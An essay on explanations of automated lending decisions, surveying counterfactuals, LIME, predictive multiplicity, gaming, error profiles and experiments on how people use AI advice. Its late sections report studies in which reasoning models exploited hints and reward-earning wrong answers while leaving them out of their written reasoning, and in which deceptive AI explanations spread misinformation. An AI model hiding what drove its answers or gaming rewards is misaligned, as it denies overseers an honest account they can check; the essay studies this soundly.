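The lender gives Alice a counterfactual explanation, telling her that she would have scored 0.61 and got the loan if her card debts had been $3,500 instead of $4,000. Alice thinks $500 is too little to matter. She is judging the explanation by intuition, as Selbst and Barocas expected people to do. Freiesleben and colleagues call this intuition "continuity", the idea that people with nearly identical records should get the same decision.

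If she is right that both records deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, because it refuses one and approves the other. But the mistake may be approving the imaginary applicant with lower debts, in which case the lender should refuse both.

A toy model shows that this can happen. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repaying is x, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. The lender's faulty model gives a score of 2x to people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x to everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.20 scores 0.40 and is refused, while a nearby record at 0.26 scores 0.52 and would be approved. Their true probabilities of repaying are 20% and 26%, so neither should get a loan, and the refusal was correct even though the counterfactual is true and the intuition is sound.

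Continuity can also mislead. Any lender that uses a threshold has to treat some pair of similar people differently, and it may have a good reason for where it sets the threshold. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may have almost the same record, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan agreement.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, runs many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sign of each weight shows whether a feature raises or lowers the score for people like this applicant. Alice could compare these signs with her intuitions, for example that a higher income should not count against her. In the toy model, LIME would correctly show that the score of someone at 0.60 falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would therefore reveal inaccurate scores nearby,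 such as the 0.90 given to a person at 0.55, but no wrong decisions, because the model approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant and all of them should get loans.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found such conflicts in a model they trained on a standard set of 1,000 German loan records. It refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, and LIME gave the amount requested a positive weight. This is a good reason to distrust the model, though the applicant may still have been a bad risk. The researchers had deliberately let the model overfit, so it learned accidental details of its training data. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving every applicant would have been correct in about 70% of cases.

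An Anchors explanation is a short rule under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. Alice might learn from one that the model nearly always refuses people like her who owe more than $3,800 and have been in their jobs for less than two years. She could respond with an intuitive rule of her own, such as that a salary like hers is enough to justify a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this conflict, too, shows only that the model makes an error on some similar case, but their counterexample uses a person whom the intuitive rule does not cover. If a sound rule does cover Alice, refusing her was wrong, and she can argue this from the rule alone, so the explanation adds nothing. Rules without exceptions are hard to find, though, since large debts can outweigh a high salary.

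### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do bear on the applicant's own case. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point, and retraining with different choices produces other models that perform about as well. One of them might give Alice 0.64 and approve her. Neither the data nor the lender's expertise would favour the model that refused her over this one.

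Now suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and 13 refuse Alice while 7 approve her. If she should get the loan, 13 models are wrong about her. If she should not, 7 are wrong. Either way, at least 35% are wrong. In general, the probability that a model produced by this process is wrong about a person is at least

min(share of models that approve, share of models that refuse).

This holds only if the lender has correct data about the applicant and no good reason to prefer the model it used. The shares also have to come from a fair sample. Someone who looked hard enough could find models that match almost any decision, so the lender should draw the comparison models at random, without regard to the applicant's data.

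The 35% shows that the lender's method is unreliable for Alice, not that she deserves the loan. If 13 models approved another applicant and 7 refused, that approval would be just as doubtful. The lender could also average the scores of its models. The average of 0.58 and 0.64 is 0.61, so Alice would get her loan, but some applicants whom the original model narrowly approved would be refused.

Incorrect feature values are the simplest kind of evidence. Suppose $2,500 of the card debt in Alice's file belongs to another woman with the same name. When the lender enters the correct figure of $1,500, the model gives her 0.66. If the lender trusts its model, it should now approve her. Otherwise, it should not have used the model to refuse her. This argument assumes that the model is right, but the argument from predictive multiplicity gives reasons to doubt it, so Alice can offer the two only as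 alternatives.

Alice could spot this mistake if she saw her data, but to show that it mattered she would need "what-if" access, which lets applicants try a limited number of other values in the model. The counterfactual explanation helped by showing her that her debts mattered, so she knew which entry to check first.

The remaining kind, overruling evidence, concerns facts the model does not use. A student flagged by software for cheating might produce early drafts and a version history. Alice might show that she has paid her rent on time for eight years, if the lender does not collect rent records. A score of 0.58 could be right for people with the same file as hers as a group, but too low for those who have also paid their rent reliably.

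Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, even when the existing model is as good as its data allow. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5, which weights both kinds of mistake equally, but the result can fail at other thresholds. Suppose 65% of a group of 200 applicants would repay. Alice's lender approves all of them and makes 70 mistakes. New evidence then splits the group into halves with repayment rates of 75% and 55%. The lender now refuses the second half and makes 80 mistakes: 25 loans to people who default and 55 refusals of people who would have repaid. Its profit rises from $10,000 to $15,000. More evidence is still better for the lender on average, but it can increase the number of people who are wrongly treated.

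For an individual with strong evidence, the main obstacle is practical. The lender usually has no estimate of how much eight years of rent should add to a score, so Alice has to persuade an employee with the authority to change the decision. Lenders may object that training extra models and answering queries is expensive and could reveal trade secrets. In reply, Freiesleben and colleagues question whether a lender that cannot support appeals should automate the decision at all.

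A lender could disclose two of these kinds of evidence, the applicant's data and the disagreement between models. The results therefore count against the usual explanations more than against disclosure in general. Overruling evidence has to come from the applicant, and the lender has to be willing to consider it.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

So far we have assumed that the lender is honest and willing to correct its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the interests of lenders and applicants often conflict, and Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail when interests conflict.

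A lender can mislead people without lying. Suppose that either lower debts or a different postcode would have got Alice the loan. The lender can tell her about the debts and leave out the postcode, which might have led her to suspect discrimination. A lender could also run LIME repeatedly and send the version it liked best, because LIME alters records at random and can give different weights each time. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 and gives LIME a 1, the lowest score, for both stability and resistance to manipulation. Anchors and a widely used counterfactual method also got 1 for stability. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the researchers drafted them with ChatGPT before revising them.

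Lying is even easier, as when a nightclub bouncer turns a man away because of his race and tells him it was because of his shoes. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan call the same difficulty with remote software the bouncer problem. Suppose Alice's lender secretly refuses everyone in her district but tells her that it refuses anyone with card debts over $3,800. Her file lists $4,000, so the explanation fits her case. Because an acceptable rule can be found to fit any single refusal, Alice cannot expose the lie from her own letter.

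To expose it, someone has to find an applicant who owed more than $3,800 and got a loan. Applicants might find one by comparing their letters. What-if access would help too, but only if the lender ran the queries on its real model. A regulator with the model and the lender's past decisions could check much more easily.

### Applicants who respond to disclosure

Companies often defend secrecy by warning that applicants will game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

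1. The system judges people by a proxy that is loose enough to leave room for manipulation.
2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change.
3. Changing them costs people less than they gain.
4. The change improves the result without making the person more deserving.

Applicants cannot change their age or a past criminal record, and they have no control over the model's objective or its training data. A lender could therefore disclose a good deal without any risk of gaming. The risk also depends on how closely the proxy follows merit. A charity that wants committed staff could ask for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, and few uncommitted people would do that just to get a job. If it asked for only ten hours in total, uncommitted people could qualify in a weekend.

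People can also respond to disclosure in ways that make decisions better. A job applicant who lies about her experience is gaming the system. But if she removes signs of her sex from her CV because the hiring software wrongly marks women down, she is correcting an error, and if she takes a course in software the job requires, she becomes a better candidate.

The same act can be gaming for one person and error correction for another. Suppose Alice's first lender announces that it marks down people who don't vote, and two applicants start voting. One was always going to repay, so her vote corrects the lender's mistake. The other will default, so his vote gets him a loan he should not have. A lender that wants to keep the rule secret therefore has to show that disclosure would help bad risks more than good ones.

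Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is a serious concern mainly for moderately accurate systems. Very accurate systems are usually hard to game, but police who reliably identify gang members by watching who visits a hideout might lose that method if the gang finds out and moves. Very inaccurate systems have little accuracy to lose. In two formal models they cite, publishing an algorithm can even improve its predictions despite gaming.

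### Lenders as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg think that warnings about gaming and trade secrets may be self-serving. They use the economic idea of a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal but has different interests and knows more about its own actions. For example, a homeowner cannot easily tell whether a builder has skimped on the foundations. In their account, the public is the principal, and organisations that make important decisions about people are its agents.

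Like Lazar's argument about political authority, this fits a welfare agency better than a private lender. Cofone and Strandburg reply that laws against discrimination, for example, give lenders duties to the public, and that outsiders cannot see how well lenders fulfil them. A critic could say that the law limits what lenders may do without making them anyone's agents. Whether or not lenders are the public's agents, they pay to improve their models and suffer from any scandal that disclosure causes, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

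These incentives can affect how a system is designed. An organisation may spend too little on accuracy, or reduce only the mistakes it would be blamed for. Police departments that use crime-prediction software will complain if it misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in the purchase. Automation also does not remove self-interest or prejudice, because people still choose the data and the objective. Amazon trained CV-screening software on its own past hiring records and found that it put women at a disadvantage.

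The same incentives affect what organisations are willing to disclose. New York City has withheld details of the lottery that assigns pupils to schools, citing both trade secrecy and the risk that parents would game it. Trade secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by letting developers recover their costs before rivals copy their work, but a public agency that paid for custom software has already covered those costs. Manufacturers' secrets rarely last for ever because rivals can eventually buy a product and take it apart, whereas they cannot buy and examine a lender's decisions in this way. The lender may also have collected much of its data as a by-product of other business, in which case the investment that secrecy protects could be fairly small.

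### Error profiles

Regulators need a way to tell honest claims of secrecy from self-serving ones without first seeing everything. Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations routinely publish how decisions differ between groups, along with an error profile that gives each group's rates of false negatives (refusing someone who deserved approval) and false positives (approving someone who did not).

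The overall error rate can hide a great deal. In this invented example, it is the same for both groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Would repay but refused | 20 | 80 |
| Would default but approved | 80 | 20 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of good payers refused | 3% | 11% |
| Approval rate | 76% | 64% |

Good payers in group 2 are four times as likely to miss out on a loan. The 80% rule of thumb from US employment law would not flag this, because 64% is about 84% of 76%. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had a similar pattern. Its overall error rates for Black and white defendants were close, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend.

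An organisation can be justified in making one kind of mistake more often than another. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent, and it is probably worse to deny food aid to a hungry family than to give it to one that could manage without. Cofone and Strandburg therefore would require an organisation with a suspicious mix of mistakes to justify it. If it cannot, a regulator can order further disclosure. It is also odd for a lender that already tolerates many undeserved approvals to resist disclosure on the ground that gaming would cause more of them.

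Further disclosure can give different audiences different information. The public might get a general description of the system, the sources of its data and its intended uses. An oversight body could see the details that applicants might exploit. Competitors might get technical information only after the developer has had time to recover its investment.

One weakness of the trigger is that groups can have different error profiles even if the model is accurate and treats everyone by the same rule. Suppose every applicant has either an 80% or a 40% chance of repaying, and the lender knows which. With a threshold of 60%, it approves everyone with the higher chance and refuses the rest. If 800 of the 1,000 people in a group have the higher chance, the lender refuses 11% of the applicants in that group who would have repaid. If only 400 do, it refuses 43%. The lender has not been careless, although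 past injustice may explain why the groups differ. Unequal profiles are therefore weaker evidence of misconduct than Cofone and Strandburg suggest, although they would let the lender make this argument.

Error profiles are also hard to measure in lending. Cofone and Strandburg answer that organisations can estimate errors from test data or by reviewing a sample of cases more closely. They also consider it a warning sign if an organisation cannot produce any profile. An estimate based only on approved borrowers could still be badly wrong about everyone else.

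Cofone and Strandburg state that they assume disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability. Their argument is therefore useful for deciding what organisations should disclose and to whom, but it cannot show that disclosure makes organisations behave better.

### When a transparent ranking helps or harms shoppers

A company may also respond to a transparency rule by redesigning its system. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, model an online platform, such as a loan-comparison site, that decides which of two products a shopper sees first. The shopper already knows what one product is worth to her. The other is new and earns the platform a higher commission. It either suits her better than the familiar product or is worth nothing to her, and the platform can tell which from its data.

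The shopper can buy the first product she sees or spend time and effort looking at the other. Some shoppers, called captives, find searching so burdensome that they always buy the first product. The rest are called searchers. A shopper who looks at the new product either learns whether it suits her or learns nothing.

If the ranking is opaque, shoppers do not know how it depends on what suits them. The platform then does best by putting the new product first for everyone, which gives shoppers no information. If the ranking is transparent, shoppers understand the rule behind it and can learn something about the products from the order. The platform can design the rule to influence what they conclude. When shoppers are already fairly confident that the new product will suit them, the platform puts it first for everyone whether or not the ranking is transparent.

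Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the new product suits only 30 shoppers in 100. It is worth 100 points to them and nothing to the others, the familiar product is worth 50 points to everyone, and a searcher loses 10 points by searching. One shopper in five is a captive, and a shopper who looks at the new product has a one-in-five chance of learning whether it suits her. The platform's best transparent rule puts the new product first for 75 shoppers, the 30 it suits and 45 others. A searcher in this group who learns nothing from looking has a 40% chance that the product suits her (30 out of 75), so it is worth 40 points to her on average. The familiar product is also worth 40 points to her after subtracting the 10 she would lose by searching, so she is just willing to buy the new one. The other 25 shoppers see the familiar product first and can be sure that it is the better one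 for them, and they benefit because they get it without searching.

If the new product suits only 10 shoppers in 100, the platform does better with almost the opposite rule. It shows the new product first to 82 of the shoppers it doesn't suit, and the captives among them buy it anyway. The other 18 see the familiar product first, although the new one would suit 10 of them better. Searchers in this group work out that the new product has a 56% chance of suiting them, so they look at it, and most of them buy it.

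These are the average values that shoppers get, after search costs:

| Shoppers the new product suits | Type of shopper | Opaque ranking | Transparent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in 100 | Captive | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| 30 in 100 | Searcher | 43.6 | 46.1 |
| 10 in 100 | Captive | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 in 100 | Searcher | 41.2 | 41.8 |

In the 10-in-100 case, transparency harms captives, and it can harm searchers too. If a look at the new product had a 35% chance of revealing whether it suited them, instead of 20%, transparency would lower their average from 42.1 points to 41.9. They would learn more by looking, so the ranking's information would be worth less to them. The platform gains from transparency in both cases, because its motive stays the same and transparency gives it a new way to influence shoppers.

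More transparency can also undo the benefit. Suppose the platform also recommends products, and shoppers understand how it chooses them. In the 30-in-100 case, it recommends the new product to the same 75 shoppers and the familiar one to the other 25, but it puts the new product first for everyone. Searchers who want the familiar product incur a search cost to reach it, and captives buy the new one whatever the platform recommends. The averages fall back to 30.0 and 43.6, the same as with an opaque ranking. Boleslavsky and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to make any product they recommend easy to inspect and buy, which would regulate how platforms rank products as well as what they disclose.

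Whether the platform uses the harmful rule depends on the mix of shoppers. It would not use the rule if it knew that everyone was a searcher. The results also assume that the platform follows the rule shoppers believe it follows, and that shoppers correctly calculate probabilities from the order of the products. Boleslavsky and colleagues treat seeing the algorithm as a stand-in for understanding it. If shoppers ignored or misunderstood the published rule, the platform could not influence them in this way and would probably go back to putting the more profitable product first.

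## Controlled experiments on explanations and notices

In formal models, people are usually assumed to understand what they are told, as the shoppers in the ranking model are. Researchers can test such assumptions in experiments by randomly choosing who sees an explanation, a notice or neither, then comparing what people understand, what they trust and how they decide.

Most participants in these experiments are in the loan officer's position rather than Alice's, because they get advice from a model and decide whether to follow it. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether an explanation would help the lender's staff notice that the model is wrong about her.

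### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it well. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group worked without a model. The rest had help from a model that computed a simple weighted sum of either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some of them saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions.

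People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following either model would have made them more accurate.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see how much the model added per bathroom corrected the overestimate less than people who couldn't.

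A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before hearing about the model, and those who then saw its weights were better at correcting its mistakes than people in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, the researchers added a message pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take these results to suggest that people were overloaded with information and overlooked the odd layouts.

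A lender could easily add warnings like that, but only for cases it can recognise as unusual. Alice's newspaper visits would not trigger one, because the software had already deleted the record of them.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved decisions only in earlier studies where the AI was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people follow the AI more would have helped. They therefore chose three tasks in which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. Two involved judging the sentiment of beer and book reviews. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, lists conditions in which 88 to 100 people each judged 50 reviews.

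AI advice helped people in these tasks, but adding explanations didn't help them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (November 2026) found similar results in a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time when it came with a written explanation, and 69.9% of the time when it didn't. They overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time, with or without an explanation. Explanations still made their decisions more accurate overall, because the AI was right about three cars in four. The same change in behaviour would have helped less with a less accurate AI.

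Some participants also saw what the photographs and the specifications each suggested. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed, which meant that agreement was not evidence that the AI was right. Participants still followed the advice more when they saw the two agree, and seeing them disagree made no difference. A loan officer who sees several of a lender's models agree could make the same mistake, especially if the models were all trained on data from the same borrowers.

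Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found that AI advice improves people's performance but that adding explanations doesn't improve it further. Another analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

In some experiments, however, explanations reduced overreliance and improved performance. Buijsman cites examples by de Jong and colleagues and by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who designed their explanations to make the AI's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where checking a drawn route is much quicker than finding one. Mishra and colleagues likewise cite evidence that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim than on whether they get an explanation.

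Lending offers few checks of this kind, because nothing in Alice's file shows whether she would repay. The facts in the file are easier to verify. If a loan officer learns from an explanation that her card debts determined the decision, he can ask whether the debts are hers. Explanations may therefore be better at exposing wrong data than wrong predictions.

### Relying on advice too little or too much

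Buijsman argues that accurate systems do not guarantee good decisions, citing experiments with hotel reviews and with the professional recruiters mentioned earlier. The original papers support this claim less strongly than his summary suggests.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to decide whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted using LIME.

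This design shows separately how people respond to good and bad advice. One measure covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ all such cases

The other covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer ÷ all such cases

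Someone who used advice perfectly would score 100% on both measures. Subtracting self-reliance from 100% gives the rate at which people switched to wrong advice, which makes the two easier to compare.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

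People who saw only the advice were about as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. Those who also saw the highlighted words did somewhat better. Their increase in switching to correct advice was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and their small increase in switching to wrong advice could easily be due to chance. This result favours explanations more than Bansal and colleagues' did, but people with explanations still rejected correct advice most of the time.

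Buijsman cites the group without explanations as evidence that people can waste the advice of a system that is 86% accurate. But the researchers deliberately picked equal numbers of reviews that the AI had classified correctly and incorrectly, so it was right about only half of those shown to participants. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50%, slightly worse than people did unaided. The experiment is useful for studying how people handle disagreement with an AI, but it does not show how they would do with an AI that was right 86% of the time.

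A lender could also tell its staff how accurate the model is. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested several kinds of help with the same task, detecting fake hotel reviews, and assigned 80 people to each. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) later reanalysed the results. It distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. People shown highlighted words and people told the model's accuracy had similar losses of the first kind, but those told the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

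Even so, people respond only weakly to accuracy figures. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time.

People may also refuse to use a model at all, even when it predicts better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and some have hoped that transparency would reduce it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. Their model had the form

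ŷ = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a curve showing how one feature, such as temperature, changes the prediction. Half the participants saw these curves. Some had to choose between using the model's predictions exactly as they were and ignoring them. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes if they chose the model, and a third group could change the predictions freely.

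Among people who had to make the choice, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors (an average of 109 bikes instead of 116), but neither difference was statistically significant. Being able to adjust the predictions had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

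The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of transparency. With 97 people in one group and 83 in the other, the observed difference of 3.7 percentage points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 18. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect on errors as small as the one they observed. They also note that participants saw the curves only once, before making any predictions, and may have given them little attention.

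In the recruiter experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked recruiters to pick candidates with good mathematical ability. He built the applications from survey data that included people's maths test scores, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received either no advice or advice from a system whose accuracy they knew. The experiment did not test explanations. The table gives his estimates for the last 32 applications, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics and excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

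| Accuracy of the advice | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one, but they made only about one percentage point more correct decisions, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). Their lead was borderline significant only on the score that also counted how confident they were (p ≈ 0.05). Buijsman's statement that recruiters did worse with the better system therefore depends on the choice of score. He also says that they clicked less with it, but that difference was not significant. A popular account by Ethan Mollick in Big Think goes further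 and says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none, but Dell'Acqua estimated that they did slightly better.

Dell'Acqua's explanation is that good advice makes people stop paying attention. Yet recruiters who paid no attention and accepted all of the better system's advice would have been right about 85% of the time. The recruiters who actually had that system rejected about a quarter of its advice and were right 74.4% of the time. Even those with perfect advice rejected some of it. The experiment therefore supports Buijsman's broader claim that a model's accuracy does not carry over to the final decision, but much of the loss came from people overriding the system when it was right.

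People can also be slow to reduce their reliance on a system when it gets worse. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who got only answers relied on it more, and continued to do so after its answers got worse. Explanations seem to have kept the others more alert. Lending models also get worse as the economy changes, so this benefit might matter even if explanations do little for accuracy while a model works well.

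### Explanations that reassure without informing

An explanation might make people trust a decision without telling them anything about it. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They showed 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals. One group got real explanations, another got placebo explanations that contained no information, and a third got none. People given placebo explanations trusted the app about as much as those given real ones.

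With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference between real and empty explanations. But it still points to a possible problem for disclosure laws. If a lender told Alice that it had refused her "on the basis of a comprehensive automated assessment", she might feel better informed without learning anything she could use.

False explanations can be persuasive too. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated how far they believed true and false news headlines after an honest or deceptive AI had classified them, either with reasons or with only a verdict. When it gave reasons, the deceptive AI was more convincing than the honest one and could increase people's belief in misinformation. This counts against the idea that people can protect themselves by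 judging the quality of an argument. Muralidharan and Savulescu partly rely on that idea when they say that wrong decisions are harder to defend.

People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether the explanations work. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations as more useful than having none, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to how much they over-relied on the AI. Participants who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less. This is only a correlation, and people who already trusted the system may have been more willing to read its explanations. Still, it suggests that a loan officer might benefit more from the documents behind a score than from a summary of the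 model's reasoning.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec varied what 103 students on an online course were told about how an algorithm had adjusted the grades other students gave them. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. This benefit disappeared when they also saw more detail about the calculation. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to trust.

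These students were closer to Alice's position than most participants are. The result suggests that a short account of the procedure can make a disappointing decision easier to accept, while the raw figures may give people more to object to. But trust is an ambiguous measure of success, because a student whose grade was wrong was better served by seeing the figures and losing trust than by being reassured.

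The decision may matter more than the explanation. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, summarise an experiment that compared five styles of written explanation, including one based on the results of an audit. Explanations generally improved people's understanding, but how fair they thought the decision was depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. If a lender surveyed its applicants about fairness, their answers would therefore reflect whether they had been approved more than how the lender's letters explained the decision.

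### Telling people that AI was involved

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied the effect of bare notices. In 13 experiments, people judged professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others who either did or did not disclose that they had used AI for a task. People consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it. This held for different wordings and for both voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Trust was even lower when someone else exposed the use of AI.

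These results give organisations a reason to avoid voluntary disclosure if they think they are unlikely to be found out. A legal duty to disclose would remove the advantage of staying silent, if someone enforced it. The experiments don't show that the loss of trust is a mistake. People who learn that a professor used AI to grade their work may reasonably trust the grade less, or they may be reacting against AI in general, and a lower trust score doesn't show which.

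A notice can also leave people's judgement of the content unchanged. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

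The two findings are compatible because Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person or organisation that used AI, while Gallegos and colleagues measured the influence of an argument that people could read for themselves. Alice's refusal differs from both cases. She has no argument to assess, and a notice could help her mainly by prompting her to ask for reasons, check her data or request a human review. Neither set of experiments measured whether notices make people do these things.

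### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Language models can write explanations of their own answers. Many also write a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. A lender that used such a model to assess applicants could send them this reasoning at almost no cost. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer.

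Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by changing the prompt and checking how the answer and reasoning change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

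Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information that the model had obtained without authorisation, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so it was not just a shorter version with details left out.

The researchers also trained models on tasks in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

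The same method could expose discrimination in lending that a single decision letter would not reveal. A tester could submit two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's name. If the model approved one and refused the other, but cited only income and debts in both cases, the stated reasons would have left out something that affected the decision.

A hint that gives away the answer is easy to use without reasoning about it, so these tests may underestimate how informative written reasoning is on harder problems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR (2025) made the hints complicated enough that models had to work through them to get the answer. The models then nearly always revealed in their reasoning that they had used the hint.

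The distinction is discouraging for lending because a name or postcode can sway a model without any written steps, so the influences that matter most under anti-discrimination law are among the easiest to leave out. The models in Anthropic's experiment are now several generations old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to check, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Lindsey reported in December 2026. Tests that change one fact at a time remain useful because they do not depend on what the model writes, but they require running the model many times, which a regulator could do and Alice usually could not.

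### Short trials and low stakes

Almost all the experiments on people lasted a single session. Participants who priced apartments saw 10 examples and then 12 test cases, and those who predicted bike rentals finished in about 20 minutes. A loan officer might use the same system every day for years.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use. They propose measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets advice. The habituation effect is the further change in someone who has had advice all along. Together they make up the total effect of introducing the system. The skilling effect is how much better or worse people decide without the system after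 getting used to it, compared with never having had it.

Suppose loan officers judge 70% of cases correctly on their own and 78% on their first day with a new system. After a year they check its advice less carefully and get only 68% right. The immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points, habituation is a loss of 10, and the total effect is a loss of 2. If the system then broke down and they got 65% right without it, the skilling effect would be a loss of 5. A one-day experiment would find only the gain of 8. Long use could also make explanations more useful, because staff might gradually learn which ones signal a mistake.

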